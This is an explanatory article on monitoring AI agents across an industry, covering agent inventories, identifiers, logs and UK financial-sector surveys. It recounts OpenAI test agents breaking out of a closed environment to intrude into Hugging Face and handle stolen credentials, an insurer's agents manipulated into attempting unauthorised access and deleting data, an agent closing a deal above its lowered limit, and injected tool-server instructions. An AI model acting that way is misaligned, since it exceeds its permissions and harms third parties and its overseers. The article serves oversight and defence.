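# Monitoring AI agent deployments across a sector for shared risks and common failures

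## Why no single organisation can see the whole

Sector-wide monitoring of AI agents combines information about the agents of many organisations in one industry to find the risks they share. An AI agent is software in which a language model plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. Businesses use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. Competing businesses often use the same models, but each can monitor only its own agents.

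A July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, shows how knowledge of a single event can be split between organisations. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. It had used a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to rebuild the timeline and list the credentials the agents had touched. It did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

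OpenAI had the rest of the evidence. According to its technical report on the incident, its responders opened a security incident on 5 July over unusual activity in an internal software store. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour connected with an internal test of its models' hacking ability, but staff still saw no link to Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders made the link on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said that the same account and the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation.

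OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. The Wall Street Journal put the announcement roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that even then the two companies' accounts of how the agents got in differed materially. The outside reviewers also had a partial view. OpenAI asked two research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although OpenAI's own chronology shows agents posting messages to one another from 12 May.

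This case is limited as evidence. OpenAI was testing these agents, not using them in its business, and it says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, better monitoring inside one company might have been enough. But that is OpenAI's own estimate, and Hugging Face could not have installed monitoring at OpenAI.

### Agents, deployments, permissions and dependencies

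*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is software that runs a loop, turning the model's output into actions and feeding the results back to the model. The scaffold gives the model its tools, memory and access to other services. A system without this loop, such as one that summarises a document when asked and then stops, does not count as an agent.

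A deployment is an agent that an organisation uses for a stated purpose, together with the agent's model, tools and permissions. If two insurers buy the same claims-handling agent, there are two deployments, and they may behave quite differently because each insurer writes its own instructions and connects its own systems.

A permission is something an agent is technically able to read, change or trigger, which can be much more than anyone wants it to do. Suppose an insurer's agent only has to read claim forms, but the account it logs in with can also issue payments. Issuing payments is then one of its permissions, whether or not its instructions mention money. A gap between what an agent can do and what people want it to do can also open partway through a task. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a manager halves a purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation,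 but the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes the deal above the new limit.

A dependency is anything a deployment relies on that somebody else supplies. This usually includes the model, and can include the cloud service that runs the software, the connector that links the agent to a mailbox or customer database, and the contractor who tested it. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a community-run tool server that many agents use. An attacker slips instructions into the server's responses, and within hours agents at dozens of organisations are carrying them out. Those organisations have no dealings with one another, and the server's operator never knew which agents would connect. Reid and colleagues also cite experiments in which poisoned tool descriptions worked well against agents.

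### One agent and a population of agents

Someone who monitors one agent wants to know whether it is doing its job within its limits, and whether a person can step in when it isn't. Someone who monitors a population of agents wants to know how they relate to each other: how many rely on the same model, whether they tend to act at the same moment, and whether an error in one is turning up in others. Even perfect answers to the questions about each individual agent would leave most of the questions about the population unanswered.

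Populations of agents can fail in two different ways. In the first, the agents affect one another. Reid and colleagues imagine a market with a few sellers and many shopping agents. One seller cuts its price slightly and the agents all switch to it at once. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents move together to the next-cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. Each agent has done what its owner asked, so an auditor who examined any one of them would find nothing to correct.

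In the second case, the agents never interact but share a faulty component. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* that agents built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on) could have the same vulnerabilities and fail in the same ways. Each organisation may well notice its own failure, but it cannot tell from its own records whether the problem is specific to its set-up or affects everyone who uses the component.

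For now, reliance on common suppliers is a stronger reason to look across a sector than runaway interaction between different organisations' agents. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents, and they had yet to see a company link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Runaway interaction between organisations is therefore mostly a future risk, at least among the companies they consulted. Common suppliers can create shared risks even if the agents never communicate with each other.

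### What each party sees

The organisation that deploys an agent has the fullest view of that deployment. It knows what the agent is for and can keep a log of its inputs, tool calls and outputs. But it may not know about every agent its own staff use, because suppliers are building agent functions into ordinary office software, and staff may start using them without anyone having decided to deploy an agent. It sees very little outside the organisation. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation cannot observe which models its counterparties' agents use unless an agreement obliges them to disclose this.

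A model provider has a wider view because it handles requests from many customers, but it often does not know what the requests are for. Chan and colleagues observe that whoever serves an AI system generally has access to its outputs and could also keep the inputs, though it may choose not to, out of respect for users' privacy. During its own investigation, Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attackers' commands, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and ran it on its own machines. A model's original developer cannot see this kind of use.

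Cloud and connector suppliers see only part of each of the many deployments they serve. Chan and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking site, which receives an agent's booking but has no record of the other steps the agent took. Suppliers' view was similarly limited in the July attack. The agents staged files in a customer's account at one outside company and ran code in a customer's container at another, the cloud firm Modal. OpenAI's investigation found no compromise of either company's platform. To those suppliers, the attack would have looked like activity on a customer's account.

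The supervisor, the public authority that oversees firms in a sector, depends mainly on what firms tell it. Public sources don't fill the gap. Reid and colleagues point out that the main incident collections, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, record harms only once they are public, and that companies keep the subtler failures they find internally to themselves, partly for fear of embarrassment. Oversight is also divided among supervisors. Chan and colleagues foresaw agents that provide both financial and legal services. In many places, two regulators would each oversee half of such an agent's work.

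The last case is an outsider who encounters somebody else's agent. Hugging Face had an excellent record of what the agents did on its systems but no way to look up who ran them. An outsider may not even know that it is dealing with software, or with how many separate parties. Reid and colleagues cite the case of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 people. An agent identifier, a label that lets others tell which agent acted and for whom, would help if the operator had attached one.

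### Three tiers and the monitoring gap

How much of this anyone can fix depends on the rules the parties share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent in the system, as with a company's internal IT help desk. It can set the rules, read all the logs and switch everything off. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment on terms they negotiate among themselves or accept from an intermediary, such as an online marketplace. Each controls only its own agents. Two divisions of one bank could count as separate organisations if they have their own systems and managers. In open environments, agents deal with unknown parties over public infrastructure, and no central body has authority over them all. The only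 common rules are those that participants have chosen to adopt.

Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier by choosing where to deploy. The July attack fits this account poorly, because OpenAI had set up its test as a closed system in which it governed every agent, and the agents reached the open internet without OpenAI deciding to operate there. The tiers still help identify who can act on a problem, but a deployment's official tier does not reliably indicate whom its failures can reach.

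They locate the "population-scale monitoring gap" in the federated tier. An organisation can fully observe its own agents but not the wider pattern, across organisations, in which those agents take part. When a failure emerges from the way agents interact, or passes from one to the next, there may be nothing wrong with any individual agent, so checks on individual agents have nothing to find. More diligent checking by each organisation does not help much, because it still examines agents individually.

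By default, organisations' logs can't be combined into a single view, because each organisation's records, account systems and monitoring stop at its own boundary. An investigator following a chain of actions across that boundary needs a common way to identify who did what. In July, two security teams made the connection manually by comparing stolen credentials. For the federated tier, Reid and colleagues suggest that participants require one another to report incidents and build shared instruments that pool their data to measure the whole population. Open environments have no central platform to run such instruments, and Reid and colleagues regard the problem there as unsolved.

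Their argument for the gap concerns agents that interact. A shared faulty component needs a slightly different argument, because each organisation has evidence of the fault but nobody compares that evidence across organisations. Both arguments support having a body that can see across many deployments, although it is disputed whether such a central view is warranted at all.

### From visibility to a sector-wide view

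In 2024, before most of today's agents were deployed, Chan and colleagues defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They wanted this information about agents already in use, because testers can't predict before release which tools a customer will connect or what instructions the customer will write. The paper assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways of getting it. It did not call for their immediate adoption, because all three raise questions about privacy and about who gains power from the data.

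A company might give an agent the long-term task of finding and hiring staff. If the agent is biased, the company may not notice for years, and the worst effects may be visible only when someone looks at how companies across the sector use agents for hiring.

Someone monitoring a whole sector looks for shared dependencies, clustered permissions and common failure patterns. Shared dependencies are the models, clouds, connectors, tools and contractors that several organisations' agents rely on, so one supplier's failure can affect them all. Permissions are clustered when a single credential, connector or supplier can exercise many of them, within one organisation or across several. A connector that can read one insurer's claims files is a modest risk. The same connector with write access at forty insurers is a much larger one, but each insurer has approved only its own share. Common failure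 patterns are failures that recur in recognisably the same form across several deployments. If three insurers' agents all begin to misread dates in the week after a model update, each insurer will probably log a small data-quality problem and fix it locally, and none will have grounds to suspect the update.

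## Recording the agents inside one organisation

An agent inventory is an organisation's list of its agents, with the owner, purpose, dependencies and permissions of each. Any comparison across a sector depends on these lists. If forty insurers can't say which model their claims agents use, a supervisor can't work out how many of them rely on the same model.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has issued guidance on such lists for finance. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published as a draft on 10 June, sets out twelve practices. Four concern how a firm governs AI as a whole, including keeping records of where it uses AI. The other eight cover individual uses, from risk assessment and testing to human oversight, security and reliance on outside suppliers.

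None of this is binding. When the FSB (2026) released the draft, it said that it did not intend to set an international standard and had not written the practices to address the recent risks from frontier models. In July, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body, asked that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive requirements. The final version came out on 15 October and is still voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), but it is firmer about agents than the draft was. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped a line from the draft about treating agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents do not reason like humans.

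### Finding the agents

An organisation usually has to combine several sources to find its agents. Procurement records are the easiest place to start, because they show which agents the organisation has bought and from whom. They omit agent functions that suppliers have added to the organisation's existing software, and agents that staff have built themselves.

Identity systems, which control who can log in to what, list the accounts and access keys that software uses. An account that has no named user and works steadily through the night is worth checking as a possible agent. But an agent that logs in with an employee's account looks the same as that employee in these records.

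Network records show traffic to model providers. Some organisations send all such traffic through a gateway, a server that forwards and records each request, so they can see what each internal system sent. These records won't reveal an agent that runs on a software vendor's servers, because the vendor's machines contact the model. Staff declarations can fill some of these gaps, and they are often the only way to learn what an agent is for. However, people forget to declare agents or don't realise they have built one.

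Each agent then needs an owner. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that legal staff at an aerospace company built without any engineers. Once the agent was handling sensitive work, someone asked how they would find out if it stopped working properly and who would be warned, and nobody knew. The FSB's June draft suggests that the people who monitor an AI system after its release should not be the people who built it, so an agent's owner may need to be someone other than its builder.

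### A model record

A hypothetical motor insurer might record that its claims-handling agent is supplied by a software vendor, reads small claims and proposes what to pay.

| Field | Entry for the claims agent | Question it helps to answer across the sector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier and owner | CLM-014; head of motor claims | Do two reports concern the same agent, and who can act on a warning? |
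| Purpose | Assess motor claims under £5,000 and propose a payment | Which insurers use agents for the same job? |
| Model and version | Model A, version of 3 June 2026, chosen by the vendor | How many insurers rely on this model, and who received a given update? |
| Host | Vendor's account with Cloud B, Dublin | Which agents stop if this data centre fails? |
| Connectors | Policy database, document store, email, payment system | Who else uses a connector that has turned out to be faulty? |
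| Credentials | One service account, which the vendor also holds; new key every 90 days | Could one stolen credential open several insurers' systems? |
| Permissions | Read policies and claims; write notes; send email; issue payments up to £5,000 | What could an attacker change after breaking into the vendor? |
| Degree of autonomy | A claims handler approves each payment; routine emails go out unchecked | At how many insurers would an error reach customers before a person saw it? |
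| Criticality | Handles 40% of motor claims; backlog becomes serious after two days | How much important work would one failure interrupt? |
| Fallback | Staff process claims by hand, at a quarter of normal volume; last test March 2026 | Would the fallbacks still work if every insurer needed them at once? |
| Incidents | 12 August 2026: misread dates on 31 claims; handler noticed before payment | Has the same failure happened elsewhere? |

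The insurer should copy the permissions from the payment system itself, because the agent's instructions mention only proposing payments, but it can also issue them. That ability can matter even if the agent normally follows its instructions. DIGIT describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use, and one tried to delete data files.

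Much of this record overlaps with the June draft. The FSB suggests that firms record each AI system's model, approved uses, importance and risk, the people accountable for it, its dependencies and its test results. Banks that use agents have added each agent's identifier, the tools it can reach, its components and its guardrails. Some large banks keep all this in dedicated software, while some with less AI use a spreadsheet. The draft's list of fields has no separate entry for credentials or fallbacks, but a sector-wide view needs both. For example, if every insurer's fallback is to hire temporary claims handlers from the same two agencies, it will fail if forty insurers' agents fail together, even though it would work for a single insurer.

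The model version is hard to fill in here because the insurer has no contract with the model's developer and has to ask the vendor. A law firm's summary published by Mondaq (2026) advises financial firms to map this sort of indirect exposure. It also covers guidance of 19 October 2026 from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, which recommends that firms consider negotiating a right to be told about model updates. The FCA says the guidance creates no new regulatory expectations, so a small insurer may be unable to get a large vendor to agree to this.

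### Keeping the record current and retiring entries

A record can become wrong even if nobody at the insurer changes the agent. In its final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. Levy and Berger add other causes: model updates, outdated search indexes, changes to the tools an agent calls and expired permissions. The agent's answers may still look normal.

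Levy and Berger propose that each agent have a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that should hold before anyone relies on it. For the claims agent, the conditions might be that it can reach the policy database, that a test question returns the current policy wording, that the payment system responds in the expected format, that every proposal includes a claim number and an amount, and that the agent's owner still works at the organisation. Software checks the conditions on a schedule and after any known change, then reports failures to the owner. Frequent checks find faults sooner but cost more and create more noise, so Levy and Berger would reserve the strictest checks for agents in important recurring work.

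There is little evidence for this method so far. Levy and Berger built a prototype that assesses an agent from its description and records, and tested it on six scenarios, such as a missing source document or an agent with no valid owner. The prototype reached the expected conclusion in all six, but Levy and Berger had written both the scenarios and the expected conclusions. They did not measure how often it would miss real faults or raise false alarms.

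The prototype's practice of marking a condition as "unknown" when it has no evidence either way is still worth copying. An insurer that can't confirm its vendor's model version should record it as unknown, because a supervisor can count unknowns but can't correct for guesses recorded as facts.

When an agent is no longer needed, its owner should first cancel its credentials, then disconnect its tools, stop any scheduled runs and decide which data and logs to keep. The inventory should keep the agent's entry, marked with a retirement date, as well as old versions of live entries. If somebody discovers in December that a June version of a model was faulty, the insurer will need to know which agents were using it in June.

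### Agent identifiers and activity logs

The inventory describes how an agent is set up. To link an entry to actual events, an organisation needs identifiers and logs.

Chan and colleagues present the agent identifier as a broader version of a watermark, a hidden mark showing that an AI system produced a text, image or recording. An identifier can also accompany the agent's requests to outside services. The insurer's software would attach a label to each one. Anybody could copy a plain label such as CLM-014, so the software can also sign the request with a secret key, and the recipient can check the signature with the matching public key.

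The label should identify the particular run as well as the deployment, so that an investigator can separate one bad claim from thousands of good ones. The model's name would not be enough, because many agents share a model. Labelling is harder when agents start other agents, because each sub-agent needs its own label and a link back to its parent. In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI labs on standards for agent identity and delegated authority, according to Mondaq, but has not yet given details.

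Each entry in the claims agent's activity log would hold the time, the run's identifier, the model version, the tool, what the agent sent it and what came back. A claim might produce six entries: the agent opens the claim form, looks up the policy, uses the model to check whether the policy covers the damage, writes a note and proposes £1,840, and then a handler approves the payment. If the agent also looked up the policies of twelve unrelated customers, those lookups would appear too. The FSB recommends in its June draft that firms watch for this kind of excess access. It also suggests logging the agent's reasoning at each decision and how it interpreted success.

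Logs from different organisations are much easier to compare if they share a format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, divides the record of a run, called a trace, into "spans". Each span is a timed record of one operation, with a link to the operation that started it. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry has standard spans for model calls and agent operations, and that active proposals would cover agents' tasks, tool calls and repair work. Even a complete trace would leave out permissions that an agent has never used. If the claims agent can issue payments but never has, its traces will look the same as those of an agent that can't.

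A software bill of materials covers another part of the record by listing a program's components and their versions. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe machine-learning models as well as ordinary code. With such lists, an insurer could quickly find every agent that contains a faulty connector. The lists would not show an agent's payment permission, which the insurer grants in its payment system. They also go out of date if the vendor switches to a new model on its own servers.

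### Logging everything or logging by risk

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that logging everything every agent does becomes impractical. Their example is a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. They say that storing and processing records of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would cost too much, though they don't give a figure. Even a bank willing to pay would lack some of the data, because it belongs to other companies that don't share it.

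Detecting problems in the logs adds further cost. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a model's output for policy violations in real time, could raise the cost of running the model by over 20%. Anthropic later reduced the extra cost from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. People still have to review what the software flags. In cybersecurity, where many alerts are false, 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. Reviewing an agent's decision about a client may take more skill than reviewing a security alert, since the reviewer has to judge whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

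Srikumar and Nguyen therefore want organisations to log at a useful level of detail and to monitor high-stakes agents more heavily. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, on which Srikumar also worked, offers three factors for deciding which agents are high-stakes: how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much freedom the agent has to choose tools, remember past sessions and plan. The claims agent handles personal data and can send emails and money, which are hard to take back, so it should get the heaviest monitoring even though its workflow is fairly fixed. An agent that summarises meeting notes can get the lightest.

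Restricting agents is often better than monitoring them when the danger is known. The insurer, for example, would do better to remove the payment permission than to pay somebody to watch for its misuse. But Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted. Their examples of failures in use include an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

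Logging by risk can miss faults that matter across a sector, because an organisation sets its tiers according to its own losses. A fault in a widely used model may first show up in low-risk agents that nobody is logging. Sampling can miss faults too. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network engineers who record perhaps one packet in a thousand, which is enough to measure traffic but would usually miss a failure that occurs once in ten thousand claims. A reasonable compromise is to keep a brief record of every run and a full log only for the higher tiers. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that a shared trace format include the model, the tools and the data accessed. A good brief record would contain those three items plus the run's identifier and outcome.

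### Why a success rate is not enough

Boston and colleagues explain why the single number many organisations would prefer to track, such as the share of claims an agent handles correctly, gives false confidence. Easy cases are far more common and dominate the average, so an agent with an average accuracy of 87% may be reliable on routine work and fail unpredictably on the complex cases where mistakes are most serious.

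Suppose the claims agent handles 950 simple claims and 50 complex ones, and gets 90% of the simple claims and 30% of the complex ones right. That is 855 simple claims and 15 complex ones, for an overall accuracy of 87%. If the agent began to fail on every complex claim, its overall accuracy would fall only to 85.5%, which a manager could easily mistake for normal weekly variation.

Boston and colleagues instead sort failures by severity and send a person only those that are critical or worse, meaning that the result is at least materially wrong or misses something significant. They tried this on an early-stage system for auditing accounts, using 220 runs on synthetic documents. Their rules sent 243 findings to human investigators and 10,210 minor ones to automatic tracking, cutting the number people had to review by a factor of about 43.

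That saves a lot of staff time, but the experiment does not show that the method catches the errors that matter. Boston and colleagues had planted errors in some of the documents, but their monitors could not tell those documents from clean ones because the system's parts were so badly connected that this hid everything else. They conclude that monitoring a new agent should start with checking whether its parts work together at all. An inventory's incident field should therefore list each serious failure separately, with its severity and the kind of case involved, next to any success rate.

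### How an inventory goes wrong

Unregistered agents are the most familiar problem. An organisation can look for them by comparing its records. Signs of an unregistered agent include a software account with no inventory entry, gateway traffic from a system that supposedly has no agent, and a model provider's bill much larger than the registered agents could account for. A single search won't be enough, because staff can build a new agent in an afternoon.

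An agent's permissions are out of date if it has lost access it needs or kept access from a task it no longer does. An agent that has lost access may carry on working from incomplete data. Comparing the inventory with the live settings in each connected system will reveal both problems. If the logs show that an agent hasn't used a permission for three months, that permission is a good candidate for removal. The FSB recommends giving agents and their sub-agents only the minimum access their tasks require.

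Silent model updates are harder to spot because the vendor may keep the same product name. If the log records the version that answered each request, the insurer can compare it with the inventory. Otherwise, it can run the same fifty old claims through the agent every week and look for a sudden change in the results. Such a change gives the insurer a reason to ask the vendor whether the model was updated, though a new prompt or database could have the same effect.

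An inventory can also list one agent three times if the claims department registers it as a claims assistant, the IT department as a service account and the procurement team as a vendor product. A shared credential usually reveals the duplication. If forty insurers made this mistake, a supervisor would count 120 claims agents instead of 40 and overstate how much the sector relied on the model those agents use.

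Merging too many entries causes the opposite error. Some of the banks in the FSB's June draft reuse one agent for several purposes, and record its risks and permitted uses both for the agent as a whole and for each purpose. If the insurer also uses its claims agent for home insurance, it has one agent and two deployments, perhaps with different permissions and different people checking the results. Giving the agent and each deployment separate identifiers lets a supervisor count both agents and deployments correctly.

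## Collecting comparable data from many organisations

Even if all forty insurers keep good inventories, a supervisor still has to combine them. It can survey the insurers or require them to file their records in a central register. It can also ask model providers what their customers' agents do, or look for signs of agents in public code and on the internet.

| Route | What it shows | What it misses | Speed | Cost | Organisations it leaves out |
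| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic survey | Firms' own account of their uses, suppliers and controls | Changes between editions; anything firms don't know about themselves | Months to collect and publish, then a long gap | Low for the supervisor; staff time at each firm | Firms that don't reply |
| Compulsory register | Individual agents, with whatever details the form requires | Unregistered agents; details that vendors withhold | Depends on how often firms must file | High, because firms must keep records in one format and somebody must check them | Firms outside the supervisor's authority |
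| Providers' usage data | What agents actually request, and from which model version | The purpose of the work and its results | Almost immediate | Low for firms; providers must analyse the data and protect privacy | Users of other providers or of downloaded models |
| Outside observation | Public code, exposed servers and public statements | Agents on internal networks | Days | Low, with no need for anyone's cooperation | Firms that keep their agents private |

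### The UK survey of October 2026

On 26 October, the Bank of England and the FCA released *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth edition of a survey of how financial firms use AI. Participation was voluntary, and firms had until 31 July to answer, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), a notice to clients from the law firm Burges Salmon. The results therefore appeared about twelve weeks after the deadline. The Bank of England describes the survey as biennial, so the July answers will be about two years old when the next edition replaces them.

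The Bank and the FCA received 196 responses, but only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which had the detailed questions about agents. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the detailed findings come from those 105 firms unless the report states otherwise, and the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes a survey of 196 firms and reports that 80% of respondents have agents, without mentioning the smaller group. A reader could therefore conclude that 157 firms have agents, when 80% of 105 is 84.

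Survey results depend heavily on which firms reply, because a few firms have a large share of the AI systems. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) states that almost half of the respondents reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most had 43% of the total. Lewis Silkin puts those ten firms' share of high-materiality systems, the ones that firms rate as having the greatest impact, at 62%. If five typical firms from that group had not answered, the survey would have missed more than a fifth of all the systems and almost a third of the high-materiality ones.

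The same problem affects comparisons over time. The share of respondents using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but Legal 500 advises caution in comparing these figures because the respondents and questions changed. The unit counted also changed, from "use cases" in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), based on 118 firms, to "systems" in the 2026 edition.

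Firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as high materiality in 2026, compared with 16% of use cases in 2024, but Wraight reports that the absolute number rose. If so, the total must have more than doubled. Some of that growth is probably real, but some may come from counting systems instead of use cases, since a single use case such as fraud detection can involve several systems.

### How much freedom firms give their agents

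DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey that divides agents into four levels of autonomy. It gives the share of full-survey respondents that had deployed agents at each level.

| Step | What the agent does | Share of firms | Approximate number out of 105 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision support | Informs or recommends; people decide and act | 80% | 84 |
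| Action within rules | Carries out actions within limits set in advance | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Acts, but needs human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Starts and completes actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to 150% because a firm with several kinds of agent appears in several rows. Another 14% of firms planned to introduce agents within a year.

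The 46% deserves at least as much attention as the 2% that summaries of the survey tend to emphasise, because those firms already let agents act, not just recommend actions. The claims agent described earlier would probably count as conditionally autonomous, since it sends routine emails unchecked but needs a handler to approve its payments.

The 2024 survey also reported 2%, but as the share of use cases with fully autonomous decision-making. The matching figures don't show that autonomy has stayed flat, because the older one covers use cases for every kind of AI, while the newer one covers two firms, each of which might run one broadly autonomous agent or several hundred.

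The most common agents were for office productivity and coding. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers, though 34% either did or planned to. No more than 9% had, or expected to have within a year, agents that execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

These answers concern what firms use agents for. An insurer whose claims agent can issue payments, but isn't supposed to, could truthfully answer that it has no agent for initiating payments. To find such cases, a survey would have to ask separately about agents' permissions, and firms would have to check those permissions before answering.

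### What firms know about their suppliers

Outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported AI systems, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. They provided 53% of high-materiality systems, up from 35% in 2024. So firms now rely on outside suppliers more for their important systems than for the rest, while in 2024 the difference was small.

Three companies accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported with cloud and computing suppliers. The three largest suppliers of models accessed through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, accounted for 54% of relationships. Lewis Silkin notes that firms classified many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but that only a minority had tested their plans for leaving a supplier.

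The top-three shares in 2024 were 73% for cloud and 44% for models. Lewis Silkin describes the change since then as growing concentration, which may well be right, but the two surveys may not have measured the same thing. In 2024, each firm listed its top three suppliers of each kind, so a firm with ten model suppliers could name only three. The Bank and the FCA then calculated shares of all the names listed. If the 2026 figures cover every relationship, the earlier method will have left out some small suppliers and made the market look more concentrated than it was, so the real increase could be larger than ten percentage points.

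Some 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of the systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% reported it for third-party systems. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for their highly material third-party systems. When such a firm tells a supervisor which model a vendor uses, it is mostly repeating what the vendor told it. The most common governance difficulty, reported by 54% of respondents, was applying their usual methods for managing model risk to vendors' products.

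A firm's answer can also become out of date because its vendor changes the model. If a vendor had switched models in August, just after the survey closed, the firm's July answer would have been wrong well before the results came out. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a forum of officials and firms that the Bank and the FCA set up, discussed in February how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. They saw these dependencies as a potential source of correlated risk. It would therefore be useful to ask firms whether the vendor can change the model automatically and whether it must tell them, as well as which model they use now.

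DIGIT reports that 94% of full-survey respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. Similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for data leakage. These gaps limit any data collection that relies on firms' own records. If a supervisor asked for monthly data instead of a survey every two years, around half of these firms might have little to send.

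The survey also collected opinions about risk. About 40% of respondents considered critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern at the time, and 63% expected them to be one within one to three years. For the large-scale exploitation of AI-related cyber threats, the figures were 57% and 80%. A supervisor can learn from these answers what firms worry about, but not how exposed they are, especially since many firms know little about their vendors' systems.

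### Why a global survey found fewer agents

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026, found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agentic AI, compared with 80% in the UK survey. The 52% is based on 352 organisations, of which 203 were fintechs (young technology-based financial companies) and 149 were traditional financial institutions. The other respondents were 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators, bringing the total to 628 from 151 jurisdictions.

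Fintechs were more likely than traditional institutions to be adopting agents, at 57% against 45%, but even fintechs were far below 80%, so the type of firm doesn't explain the gap.

The two surveys also differ in what counts as having an agent. The Cambridge figure includes the 29% of firms that were still running pilots. Only 23% were scaling up their agents or transforming their business with them. The UK survey asked about deployed agents, and a firm counted even if its agents only supported human decisions. Some of those agents may be simple assistants that don't act through tools. A firm in the Cambridge sample that thought of such assistants as ordinary generative AI would not have reported them as agentic.

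Timing and geography probably contributed as well. The Cambridge answers are at least two months older than the UK ones, and the field was growing quickly. Many of the Cambridge answers also came from firms that spent little on AI, with 53% of the financial firms spending less than $100,000 a year on it.

The longer UK questionnaire may have had the largest effect. The 80% excludes 91 firms that replied but did not complete the questionnaire, and firms with little AI to describe may have been the least willing to finish it. If none of those 91 had agents, the share across all 196 would be 43%. If every AI user among the 196 had agents, it would be 86%. The Cambridge figure lies within that range, so the two surveys' results may be consistent. The available figures are not enough to determine how much each of these differences contributed.

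Other surveys show how much the choice of respondents can change a result. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The Bank and the FCA had found 75% a few months earlier. The official survey covered the wider economy, where larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to use AI. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports that 99% of UK firms used AI in a survey by the software supplier Finastra, which questioned more than 1,500 senior executives at large financial firms. The Finastra figure may describe large banks fairly, but it would badly mislead a supervisor interested in small brokers.

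### Compulsory registers

A register avoids the problem of firms choosing whether to answer, and it can list each agent separately, whereas a survey usually collects totals. If a model update turned out to be faulty, a supervisor could use the register to find which insurers to contact. With anonymous survey results, the supervisor could only estimate how many insurers might be affected.

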